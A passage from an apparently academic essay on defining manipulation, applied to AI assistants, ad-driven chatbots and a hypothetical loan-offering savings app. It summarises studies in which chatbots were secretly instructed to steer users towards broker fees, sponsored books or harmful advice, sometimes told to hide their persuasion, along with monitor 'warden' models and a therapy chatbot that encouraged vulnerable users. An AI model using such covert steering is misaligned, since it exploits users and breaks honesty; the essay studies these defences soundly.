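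This explanation is plausible, but it means the effect may persist because people keep seeing the posts, rather than because they formed a new preference that would survive without them. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. Nobody surveyed the participants again months later. Together, the three experiments show that feeds can slightly change political attitudes within weeks, but they don't show that the changes last once the posts stop.

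*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports chatbot trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal numbers to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking versions, people gained no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, and their desire to continue began to track their enjoyment of the conversations less closely. This could be an early sign of dependence, but it isn't necessarily a preference change, because a person can feel drawn to a chatbot every evening and still prefer evenings without it.

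## Whether manipulation must be hidden

In variant C of the savings case, the woman can read a notice explaining why she is seeing a loan offer at one in the morning. Whether the notice stops the offer from being manipulation depends on whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, makes the best-known argument that it must be.

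### The definition clause by clause

On their definition, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. There are four conditions:

- The influence must be intentional. A news report about job losses might frighten the woman into borrowing, but the newspaper would not have manipulated her. Variant D is awkward for this condition, because nobody chose the timing.
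- It must be covert. The person isn't consciously aware of it, and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. A shopper who overlooks a large "paid advertisement" sign is unaware of it but could easily have seen it, so the influence on him isn't hidden.
- It must be aimed at how the person decides. An operator who freezes her account until she signs is changing her options instead.
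- It must exploit a vulnerability. This could be a bias that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or something personal, such as a particular fear or debt. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that designers cannot use the second condition until somebody specifies what has to be hidden. It could be the attempt to influence the user, its intended outcome, the psychological mechanism it relies on, the profile it uses, or who is paying for it. If hiding how a message was produced also counts, then any message that a model wrote without a label saying so would be manipulative, which seems far too broad.

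### The argument for covertness

Persuasion and coercion are very different morally, but both are usually open. Someone who hears an argument or a threat knows that another person wants something from them. The target of manipulation typically finds out later, if at all, and feels tricked.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation must be hidden because people can allow for influences they are aware of. People are always under many influences, but they don't feel constantly manipulated because they can usually notice them. A customer who knows that a salesman earns a commission can discount his enthusiasm when making her decision, but she can't do this if he hides the commission.

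The view that manipulation must be hidden works well for framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting. It also explains why manipulation seems hostile to reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an influence that a person does not notice would also seem to escape her critical reflection.

### Open manipulation

People often call an influence manipulative even when it is open, which counts against the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and adolescents who press a friend to smoke. The target of a guilt trip also usually knows exactly what the other person wants. Klenk adds an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and companies that make a subscription tiresome to cancel. The buyers and subscribers may be fully aware of these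 tactics.

Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation. On their view, we can call someone who does it manipulative because he often tries to manipulate people, but he succeeds only if his target doesn't realise what he is doing. This may be true of some guilt trips, but not of the teenager's, who never tried to hide anything and may well get the phone.

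The cookies are easier to accommodate. A buyer can smell them and know why the agent baked them, yet be unable to tell how much the smell adds to her fondness for the kitchen, so part of the mechanism is still hidden. But this reply applies to too many cases, because people can rarely tell how strongly anything influences them. A friend's good argument may be more persuasive because of his pleasant voice, and that doesn't make it manipulation.

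Defenders could also say that a tiresome cancellation process is mild pressure rather than manipulation, since it works by making it more difficult to leave. This is reasonable, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein already uses a separate word, "sludge", for deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be.

Other philosophers still require covertness, but of the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions different from the real ones, as when Iago poses as Othello's friend. This still leaves out the teenager, whose intention is obvious. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure the intention and make it deniable. That covers the parent who sighs that he'll be fine alone at Christmas, because he can insist that he meant it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether nagging and peer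 pressure need plausible deniability, either to work or to count as manipulation.

None of these replies deals with nagging. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can insist that nagging isn't manipulation, despite ordinary usage, but then their definition is a proposal about how to use the word. Covertness is probably a common feature of manipulation rather than a necessary one. Definitions based on pressure, or on indifference to a person's reasons, fit these cases better.

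Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If manipulation is hidden by definition, it stops being manipulation once exposed, which invites people to fight it by telling potential victims to be more alert. Klenk thinks it would be better to regulate the manipulators. This objection doesn't show that the definition is false, and someone who accepts the definition can still put the duty of disclosure on the operator. But it identifies a real danger, because an operator could publish a notice like the one in variant C, change nothing else, and claim that any customer who still borrows is solely to blame.

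### Variants B and C

The table shows what the woman can see in each case.

| | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants to influence her | Visible, since it is plainly an offer | Visible |
| The aim is a loan sign-up | Visible | Visible |
| Worry makes her more likely to accept | Hidden | Hinted at |
| The system has recorded that she worries at night | Hidden | Visible |
| Lenders pay the operator a commission | Not on the screen | Not on the screen |

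If covertness meant only hiding the fact of influence, B would not be manipulation, because anyone can recognise a loan offer. Susser and colleagues would presumably count it, since the operator deliberately timed the offer to exploit her anxiety and she cannot easily find this out. C is probably not manipulation on their account if the notice is accurate and easy to read. She could still object that the operator is exploiting her, or that a notice is little help to someone anxious and half asleep.

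If awareness lets people correct for an influence, fewer customers should sign up in C than in B. Researchers have tested this prediction on other kinds of influence. Their results help show whether disclosure protects people, but they can't establish whether manipulation must be hidden by definition. A drop in sign-ups would show that secrecy helped the operator, but it wouldn't show that open influence is never manipulation.

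### Warnings from a second model

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people each discuss four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, how much of their computer a coding agent could access, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high broker fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation, but couldn't block or edit anything.

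The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop ranged from 45 percentage points in the investment task to 19 in the hiring task, where it could have been due to chance. Giving the AI people's personality scores made no significant difference.

The warden also reduced the success of honest assistants by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In a much larger set of simulated conversations, honest assistants' success fell by 14.8 points.

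The warden also weakened the influence of advice from an assistant with nothing to hide, which should not have happened if it worked only by revealing hidden influence. Some of the protection may therefore come from general suspicion, or from the warden's advice about what to do. Wachowiak and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect came from the warden's presence, its alerts or its advice. In the simulations, instructing the target model to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens, though several other wardens worked better.

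### Marking the tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed kind of exposure. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic they felt unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push a harmful objective, for example by encouraging risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained the tactic and identified the hidden incentive.

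Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective and people with it moved 3.3 points. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

This is the strongest evidence that exposure weakens an influence, but the interface took its tags from the tactics the chatbot had planned before writing, an advantage no real product would have. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The trial also tested the warning, tags, explanations and summary together. It had no group that saw only the general warning and none that saw tags on honest advice, so it can't show how much of the effect depended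 on exposing the tactics accurately.

### Training people beforehand

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes meant to prepare people before they meet a persuasive AI. The player acts as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing replies that people would reward. Some of the material covers emotional appeals and personalisation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

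The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to a children's charity, another tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels while favouring certain "featured" ones. No real money changed hands. Trained participants had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, with an interval from 4% to 65%. If half of the untrained participants were persuaded, that would mean about 37% of the trained ones were.

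The tutorial probably didn't work by exposing anything hidden. Two of the three chatbots openly asked for money. The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but neither those scores nor trust in AI predicted who resisted. People who took the tutorial were also persuaded less often by the charity appeal, so it may have made them harder to persuade in general. That doesn't protect people when they have a good reason to donate.

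### Adapting to heartbeats and pupils

*Sensed but Not Told* reports an experiment on a profile that users couldn't see. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received these signals and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers revealed the sensing after the second conversation, so each person had one conversation with sensing and one without it before the disclosure, and one of each afterward.

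Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their signals. Afterwards the gap was only 0.33 points, which could have been due to chance. But across all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals, and the researchers found no evidence that this effect differed after the disclosure.

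After the disclosure, people may have thought less of the chatbot without resisting it any better. The evidence for this is thin, because a sample of 24 could easily miss a real difference. The disclosure also always came in the middle of the session, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the lower ratings. The experiment also doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, and that change in style may be enough to explain its influence.

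One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The researchers had disclosed the source of the profile but not how the chatbot used it. The notice in variant C has a similar gap, because it gives the reason for the timing but doesn't explain how worry affects a person's judgment of a loan.

### Sponsored recommendations

The most relevant evidence for the savings case comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the last column is explained below.

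| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same without labels, and with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

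Random choice would give 20%, so the sales talk mattered a lot and the books' position had little effect. The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1.

Labels may still be useful in other settings. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the other books, and a reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to reject it because of a label. The DISARM chatbot pushed harmful advice, so its users had much more to gain from resisting. A label might also matter more for an expensive loan than for a free book. The two kinds of disclosure differed too, since the labels showed which books the chatbot was promoting, while DISARM pointed to the particular phrases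 used to manipulate users.

The chatbot was less effective when it was instructed to hide its persuasion, which is surprising if manipulation depends on secrecy. But a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion probably can't praise a book as strongly, so the comparison changes both the sales pitch and how visible it is.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares labelled and unlabelled advertisements in models' answers, notes that there has been comparatively little systematic study of disclosure's effects. Disclosing AI authorship doesn't seem to help much. Fan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

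Users may have another defence that doesn't depend on spotting the influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their operator gently nudged them. According to the paper's full title, a thirty-token request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A user could make this request every time without knowing who had paid for a recommendation.

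### Advertising in assistants today

The business these experiments studied now exists. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers, and that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*.

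Platforms have mostly kept labelled advertisements separate from the assistant's own answer, so these advertisements are more like the neutral listings in the book experiment than like the chatbot that promoted books in conversation. This may be changing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user can click on an advertisement and start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The user has good reason to expect a sales pitch, but the book experiment suggests that expecting one may not make it much less effective.

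Users also can't see why an advertisement was chosen as easily as they can see that it was paid for. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction for the ad space. A "Sponsored" label doesn't show which of the user's remarks led to the advertisement.

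### Asking people whether they noticed

When researchers measure covertness by asking people afterwards whether they noticed any influence, the answers are hard to interpret, as the book experiment shows. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or steering, and those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

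With the promoting chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and their answers were about 80% accurate, which gives the score of 17.9%. People who noticed something usually knew what it was. But with the search engine, the few who reported bias were only 24.4% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Participants who say "yes" may have noticed bias, or they may just be answering a leading question politely.

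The group with labels scored only 35.1%, even though the researchers had warned them and marked the sponsored books on the screen. Most of them probably saw a label. The researchers suspect that participants didn't connect sponsorship with bias in the chatbot, so a person could know that a book was sponsored and still answer "no". The question doesn't distinguish between noticing the payment, the aim and the sales technique.

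Noticing an influence is also different from resisting it. Smith and colleagues point out that a user may recognise manipulation and still follow the advice, or reject the advice without ever identifying the manipulation. In their trial, the interface lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than it lowered their intention to act on its advice. Even when the tags were visible, people directly challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages. Smith and colleagues also note that disclosure can backfire, citing earlier research in which some people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

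Susser and colleagues' definition requires that the person couldn't easily have discovered the influence by trying. A survey about what people happened to notice can't test this, because most of them weren't trying. In a better experiment, researchers would offer the same loan at the same hour to two randomly chosen groups, show the notice to only one, and compare how many people sign up. They could then ask a third group to use whatever the app lets them see to work out why the offer appeared when it did. If hardly anyone could, the influence would be covert in the sense the definition requires, whatever the first two groups remembered.

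## Bypassed reason, trickery, pressure and indifference to reasons

If manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, something else must separate it from rational persuasion and coercion. Philosophers have proposed four main candidates: manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, it tricks them, it pressures them, or the influencer doesn't care whether the influence gives them reasons. On some of these definitions, variant D of the savings assistant, in which an optimiser found the hour of the loan offer, isn't manipulation.

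### Bypassing or impairing reason

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one account, it does this by bypassing reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would do this, but people greatly exaggerate how well such messages work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Few everyday tactics resemble them. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has still thought about what to do.

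A looser version is far too broad because it counts every influence that doesn't work through conscious deliberation as manipulation. Klenk gives the counterexample of testimony, which people often accept at face value because the source seems credible. Telling a traveller when the last train leaves doesn't manipulate her. A photograph of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative, and neither is dressing up for a job interview.

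Defenders of the definition could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions. The photograph would then not count as manipulation, because a smoker is right to fear lung disease. But they would have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, and that is close to what we needed the definition for.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation impairs reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They can do so by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. On this view, the manipulator relies on the person's continued reasoning and exploits it.

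Renzo's definition handles the same examples better. The traveller who hears about the last train is better able to act on her reasons, and so is the smoker, if he knew the risk but never took it seriously. The interview is a harder case, because the candidate hopes to gain from something that is hardly evidence. Perhaps the jacket shows that he takes the interview seriously, which is a fair reason to think slightly better of him. If he wears it to distract the interviewer from a bad reference, it starts to look like manipulation, which seems the right result.

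The hardest case for these accounts comes from Moti Gorin. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses a version in which a politician finds that voters care about the environment. She doesn't care about it herself, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it because this will get her elected. Gorin thinks that she manipulates them, although they have reasoned perfectly well. He defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. The politician chooses her arguments to win votes, and she would have argued the opposite if that had been more popular.

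Someone who prefers Renzo's definition can reply that the politician is cynical but not manipulative. Her voters may have a complaint about deception, since they probably think she means what she says and will act on it in office. But her arguments about the environment did not harm their reasoning.

Renzo's definition also depends on which reasons count. Suppose a charity's chatbot persuades a man to give away his rent money. He may have had a moral reason to give it away and a prudential reason to keep it. The definition can't settle whether the chatbot manipulated him until someone decides which reason he should have responded to. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several similar distinctions, including the one between reasons a person has and reasons they believe they have.

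### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator leads someone astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulative action is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

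Shakespeare's Iago is the best case for this account. He gets Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful, largely through insinuation and irrelevant "evidence" such as a misplaced handkerchief. Othello ends up with a false belief, misdirected attention and unjustified jealousy. The account explains why all of this is manipulation, while an account limited to lying would miss most of it.

People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count, and he chooses the influencer's. Just as lying means asserting what the speaker believes is false, whether or not it is, manipulating means pushing someone away from what the manipulator considers ideal for them. Noggle adds that under another standard, people would often manipulate others without any way of knowing it.

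The same technique can therefore be manipulation in one case and not in another. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener feels as sad as the speaker thinks their suffering deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation. For the same reason, the photograph of the lung does not count as manipulation.

But on this account, many sincere attempts to influence people do not count as manipulation. One critic, Gillian Brock, raised the case of an advertiser who uses emotional techniques and honestly believes that the emotions are appropriate. Noggle answers that this advertiser is not manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely believes the earth is flat is not lying when they say so.

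Werner (2024) takes this much further in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. He imagines Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them, so on an influencer-centered account he can never manipulate anyone. Werner also describes a racist school principal who deliberately condescends to a student because he thinks that people like her ought to feel afraid.

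Noggle could reply that we can condemn these people for other vices, as he already says about racists. That is true, but Werner points out that Noggle also describes manipulators as people who treat their victims like machines, which is what Egon does. The objection also applies to companies. If a firm's managers sincerely believed that everybody should spend six hours a day on their app, then on Noggle's account nothing they did to bring this about could be manipulation.

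### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, keeps the core of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. The core correctly counts baking cookies before a house viewing as manipulation and excludes putting them in a bakery's open window, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy cookies.

The trouble comes from cases of excessive self-interest. Suppose an adviser tells a president that starting a war will help him win re-election, and the president starts one. The president has fallen well short of the ideals for compassion and guilt, as the adviser knew he would. But the adviser only gave accurate information about the president's interests, and Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation.

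Manipulation can benefit its target. In another of Barnhill's cases, a nurse manipulates a stubborn heart patient into taking his medicine by asking him flirtatiously. Requiring that manipulation harm its target would exclude the adviser, but it would also exclude the nurse. Barnhill instead requires that the person fall short of the ideals in a way that typically isn't in their self-interest, or probably isn't in the present situation. The nurse's case meets this condition because making medical decisions to please a flirtatious nurse is typically a bad policy, even though it worked out this time.

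The draft also excludes lying and simple intimidation, and Barnhill admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc. If a stranger at a clearance sale glares at a shopper until she lets go of a coat, he has made her fall short of an ideal, but Barnhill would say that he overpowered her will rather than manipulated it.

Peer pressure is the hardest case for any trickery account. Suppose a boy's friends tell him they will stop inviting him out unless he smokes. If they mean it, he is right to believe them, and there is nothing wrong with wanting to keep his friends. As Jongepier and Klenk observe, pressure gives a person a real reason to give in. They suggest that a condition about self-interest might help, but adding Barnhill's self-interest clause to Noggle's definition only narrows it, so the clause can't bring in a case the definition left out.

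Noggle has since offered a different reply. In his "Mistake Account" (2025), manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In cases of pressure, the mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. The boy thinks he shouldn't smoke, but the discomfort of refusing wears him down until he smokes. This probably describes many teenagers. But another boy might calmly decide that keeping his friends is worth one cigarette. He hasn't acted against his judgment, though his friends treated him the same way as the first boy's did.

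### Pressure short of coercion

An influential 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describes a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug. If the doctor convinces the patient that he needs it, this is rational persuasion. If the doctor gives him no real choice, it is coercion. The doctor might instead make it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes the drug to stay on good terms. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

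On this account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver distinguish the two by saying that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. The account works best for nagging, emotional blackmail and the boy with the cigarette, which are the cases trickery accounts explain least well.

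Iago manipulates Othello without putting pressure on him, so not all manipulation is pressure. Most writers in this tradition would accept that, since they claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people. Faden and Beauchamp themselves recognise a separate category of psychological manipulation. Barnhill quotes their description of it as "causing changes in mental processes other than those involved in understanding", and objects that this would include flirtatiously asking someone out.

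Pressure probably isn't always manipulation, either. A tenant who says she will move out unless the landlord repairs the boiler is pressuring him, but this is ordinary bargaining. In one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, published in 1978, Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he supposes will make the person unable to resist. The patient's fear of upsetting a doctor is such a weakness, but the landlord's wish to keep his tenant isn't. This seems to be an improvement, but the weakness now explains why an act is manipulative more than the pressure does.

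### Indifference to reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks at what manipulators fail to care about. On this definition, a person acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method.
- They disregard whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator's attitude is roughly "I want you to do this, and I would have used this method even if it didn't show you why you should." The attitude need not be conscious. Klenk originally called it "carelessness" but later preferred "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully.

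Under this definition, whether influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chose the method. A car salesman may believe that a customer needs a new car, but he still manipulates her if he appeals to her pride simply because pride sells cars. The definition's main attraction is that it covers Iago, the doctor and Gorin's politician without listing trickery and pressure separately.

The indifference view still has some difficulty with pressure. A robber needs his victim to understand that the gun is a reason to hand over the wallet. Jongepier and Klenk therefore say that coercers, unlike manipulators, care about reasons, which distinguishes coercion from manipulation. But the boy's friends also need him to treat their threat as a reason, so by the same argument they aren't manipulating him. In *(Online) Manipulation* Klenk instead accepts that coercion may be a form of manipulation.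 That is more consistent, though it gives up the usual idea that the two are distinct.

### A design chosen by automatic A/B testing

Companies often choose designs by A/B testing, in which software shows one version of a page to some visitors and another to the rest, then compares the results. Some tools automatically switch everyone to the version that did better. Klenk takes this example from Harry Brignull's 2023 book on deceptive design.

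Suppose a subscription service uses a tool to test two versions of a page, one with a cancel button at the top and one that hides the button behind five screens. More people stay subscribed with the second version, so the tool keeps it. The owner wanted more revenue and never looked at the winning page.

If a manager had deliberately hidden the button to wear people down, many people would call it manipulation. On trickery accounts, the automatic version isn't manipulation, because neither the owner nor the tool tried to lead anyone astray. On Noggle's account, an influence counts as manipulation only if it moves people away from what the influencer considers ideal for them. The tool has no view about what subscribers should believe, want or feel, so it has no ideal to lead them away from, even if a behavioural test showed that it picked the five screens because of their effect on revenue.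 A language model is a less clear case because it can write at length about which emotions are appropriate, but it is hard to establish whether it holds those views.

One could conclude that the five screens aren't manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out alternatives. Some philosophers say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". One could also trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. This fits Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how.

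The indifference account applies more directly. The owner set up a process that would keep whatever earned the most, and he was indifferent to how it did so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) also offers a version that depends on what a design feature is for, rather than on the owner's attitude. The five screens are there because they keep people subscribed, not because they show people why they should stay. Another of Klenk's examples is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos that will hold a user's attention and doesn't check whether an extremist video gives the user any reason to watch.

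### Music, comfort and well-rated answers

Now suppose a clearer price table wins the next A/B test. The tool keeps it for the same reason it kept the five screens, so both seem to count as manipulative on the indifference account, even though the table helps customers decide.

Music raises a similar worry. A café owner picks the cheerful songs that best put customers in a good mood. Klenk replies, in partial answer, that people often have good reasons for feelings they haven't reflected on, and that a method can reveal these reasons without making anyone deliberate. A requiem may do this by helping mourners feel what they have lost. But the café's songs don't reveal any reason to be cheerful, so they still count as manipulation.

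Jongepier and Klenk say much the same about comforting a friend, which they call arguably manipulative but fine. Klenk doesn't treat "manipulation" as a term of criticism. Parents often get small children to do things without appealing to reasons that the children couldn't yet grasp, and Klenk suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible. So on this account, music and comfort can be manipulative without being wrong. But if a hug can be manipulative, critics of the savings assistant need to do more than call it manipulative to show what is wrong with it.

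Accurate answers are a bigger problem when applying the account to AI. Suppose developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, and it explains mortgages accurately because users rate accurate explanations highly. The chatbot resembles Gorin's politician, who gives good arguments because they win votes. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would be "not at all helpful" for telling legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

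As a first step, Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A difference would be a sign of indifference. The accurate explanation and the price table pass this test. The five screens fail, because a designer trying to explain the benefits of a subscription would not hide a button. But the politician also passes, since a sincere environmentalist would have used the same arguments. The test therefore gives a different result from the definition it is supposed to help apply.

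The test seems more useful than the definition for judging a single answer, because a user who receives good reasons has little to object to. But when judging a whole system, it matters that the system gives good reasons only when they serve its objective. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot responded appropriately to most of its simulated users, but encouraged the vulnerable 2% in their harmful plans. Someone who applied the test only to conversations with the majority would have found nothing wrong.

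Developers could also remove some of the indifference by having experts check the chatbot's explanations and using ratings only to choose among the accurate ones. The system would then no longer disregard whether its answers gave people reasons, so it would not count as manipulative under Klenk's original definition. It might still count as manipulative under the later wording, where avoiding manipulation requires that the aim of revealing reasons explain the choice of method, because ratings would still determine which accurate answer was chosen.

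Jongepier and Klenk raise further objections to the account, which they call the negligence view. It may be too far from how people ordinarily talk about manipulation. Indifference may also be harmless where nobody has a duty to care. A poker player, for instance, doesn't owe opponents any reasons. Finally, it is unclear whether something must be capable of following norms of care before it can violate them. Asking what a feature is for avoids this last problem, but the answer is easiest to find when there is a record of how the feature was selected, as in an A/B test. It is much harder to say what one sentence from a language model is for when the model's training combined several rewards.

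### Joining several criteria

If no single criterion covers every case, a definition can list several. Kenton and colleagues did this in a 2021 paper on the alignment of language agents. As Klenk describes their definition, manipulation occurs through trickery, pressure or bypassing rationality. They chose a broad definition because a developer who guards against more kinds of influence should end up with a safer system, but they conceded that it might be "too wide-ranging".

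Klenk objects that such a list inherits the false positives of every item on it, so if "bypassing rationality" includes ordinary testimony, the whole definition does too. Klenk adds that the list doesn't explain what its items have in common, and that different items call for different remedies. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but does little for someone facing pressure.

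Defenders can treat the items as signs of manipulation that add up, though none is enough alone. Developers already build classifiers for hate speech in roughly this way. Klenk doubts that this would work for manipulation, because the words alone often don't show whether a statement is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Context would help here, but a developer would need to know which facts about it to collect.

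The safety argument is also weaker than it looks, because false alarms do harm if they lead developers to remove warmth and vividness from a system's answers, including answers that would help a smoker take a risk seriously. A broad list is more useful for deciding which conversations a person should review than for deciding automatically what a system may say.

### Doing without a definition

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation cannot be defined. She listed features related to it, including deceptiveness, pressure, subtlety and ulterior motives, and held that none is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting, and jokes about falling back on it when readers raise many counterexamples. Manipulation can still be studied without a definition. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study without an exact rule for where a mountain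 begins.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen develops this idea in a 2025 book. He thinks that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends on several features:

- The influencer intends to work on the person in this mechanical way.
- The influence gets inside the person's head.
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
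- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects that the person doesn't want.
- It departs from what one would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many of them come in degrees, so manipulation has no sharp boundary. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He considers many of the small ways people put each other at ease, such as calming someone's insecurities at a party, both manipulative and important for getting along. He thinks manipulation seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples.

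Cohen's approach explains why people argue about borderline cases and why neither side can win with a definition. But it offers little guidance on how much weight to give each feature, so two people could agree on every fact about the savings assistant and still rank variants B and C differently.

In 2016 Cass Sunstein called an action manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage or appeal sufficiently to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" helps with the problem of testimony, because a person who is told the time of a train needs little reflection to accept it. Klenk objects that many influences aren't manipulative even though they make no attempt to engage deliberation, and that Sunstein's definition depends on an unstated theory of appropriate influence. This is fair, since applying the definition requires deciding how much reflection a loan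 offer needs compared with a train time.

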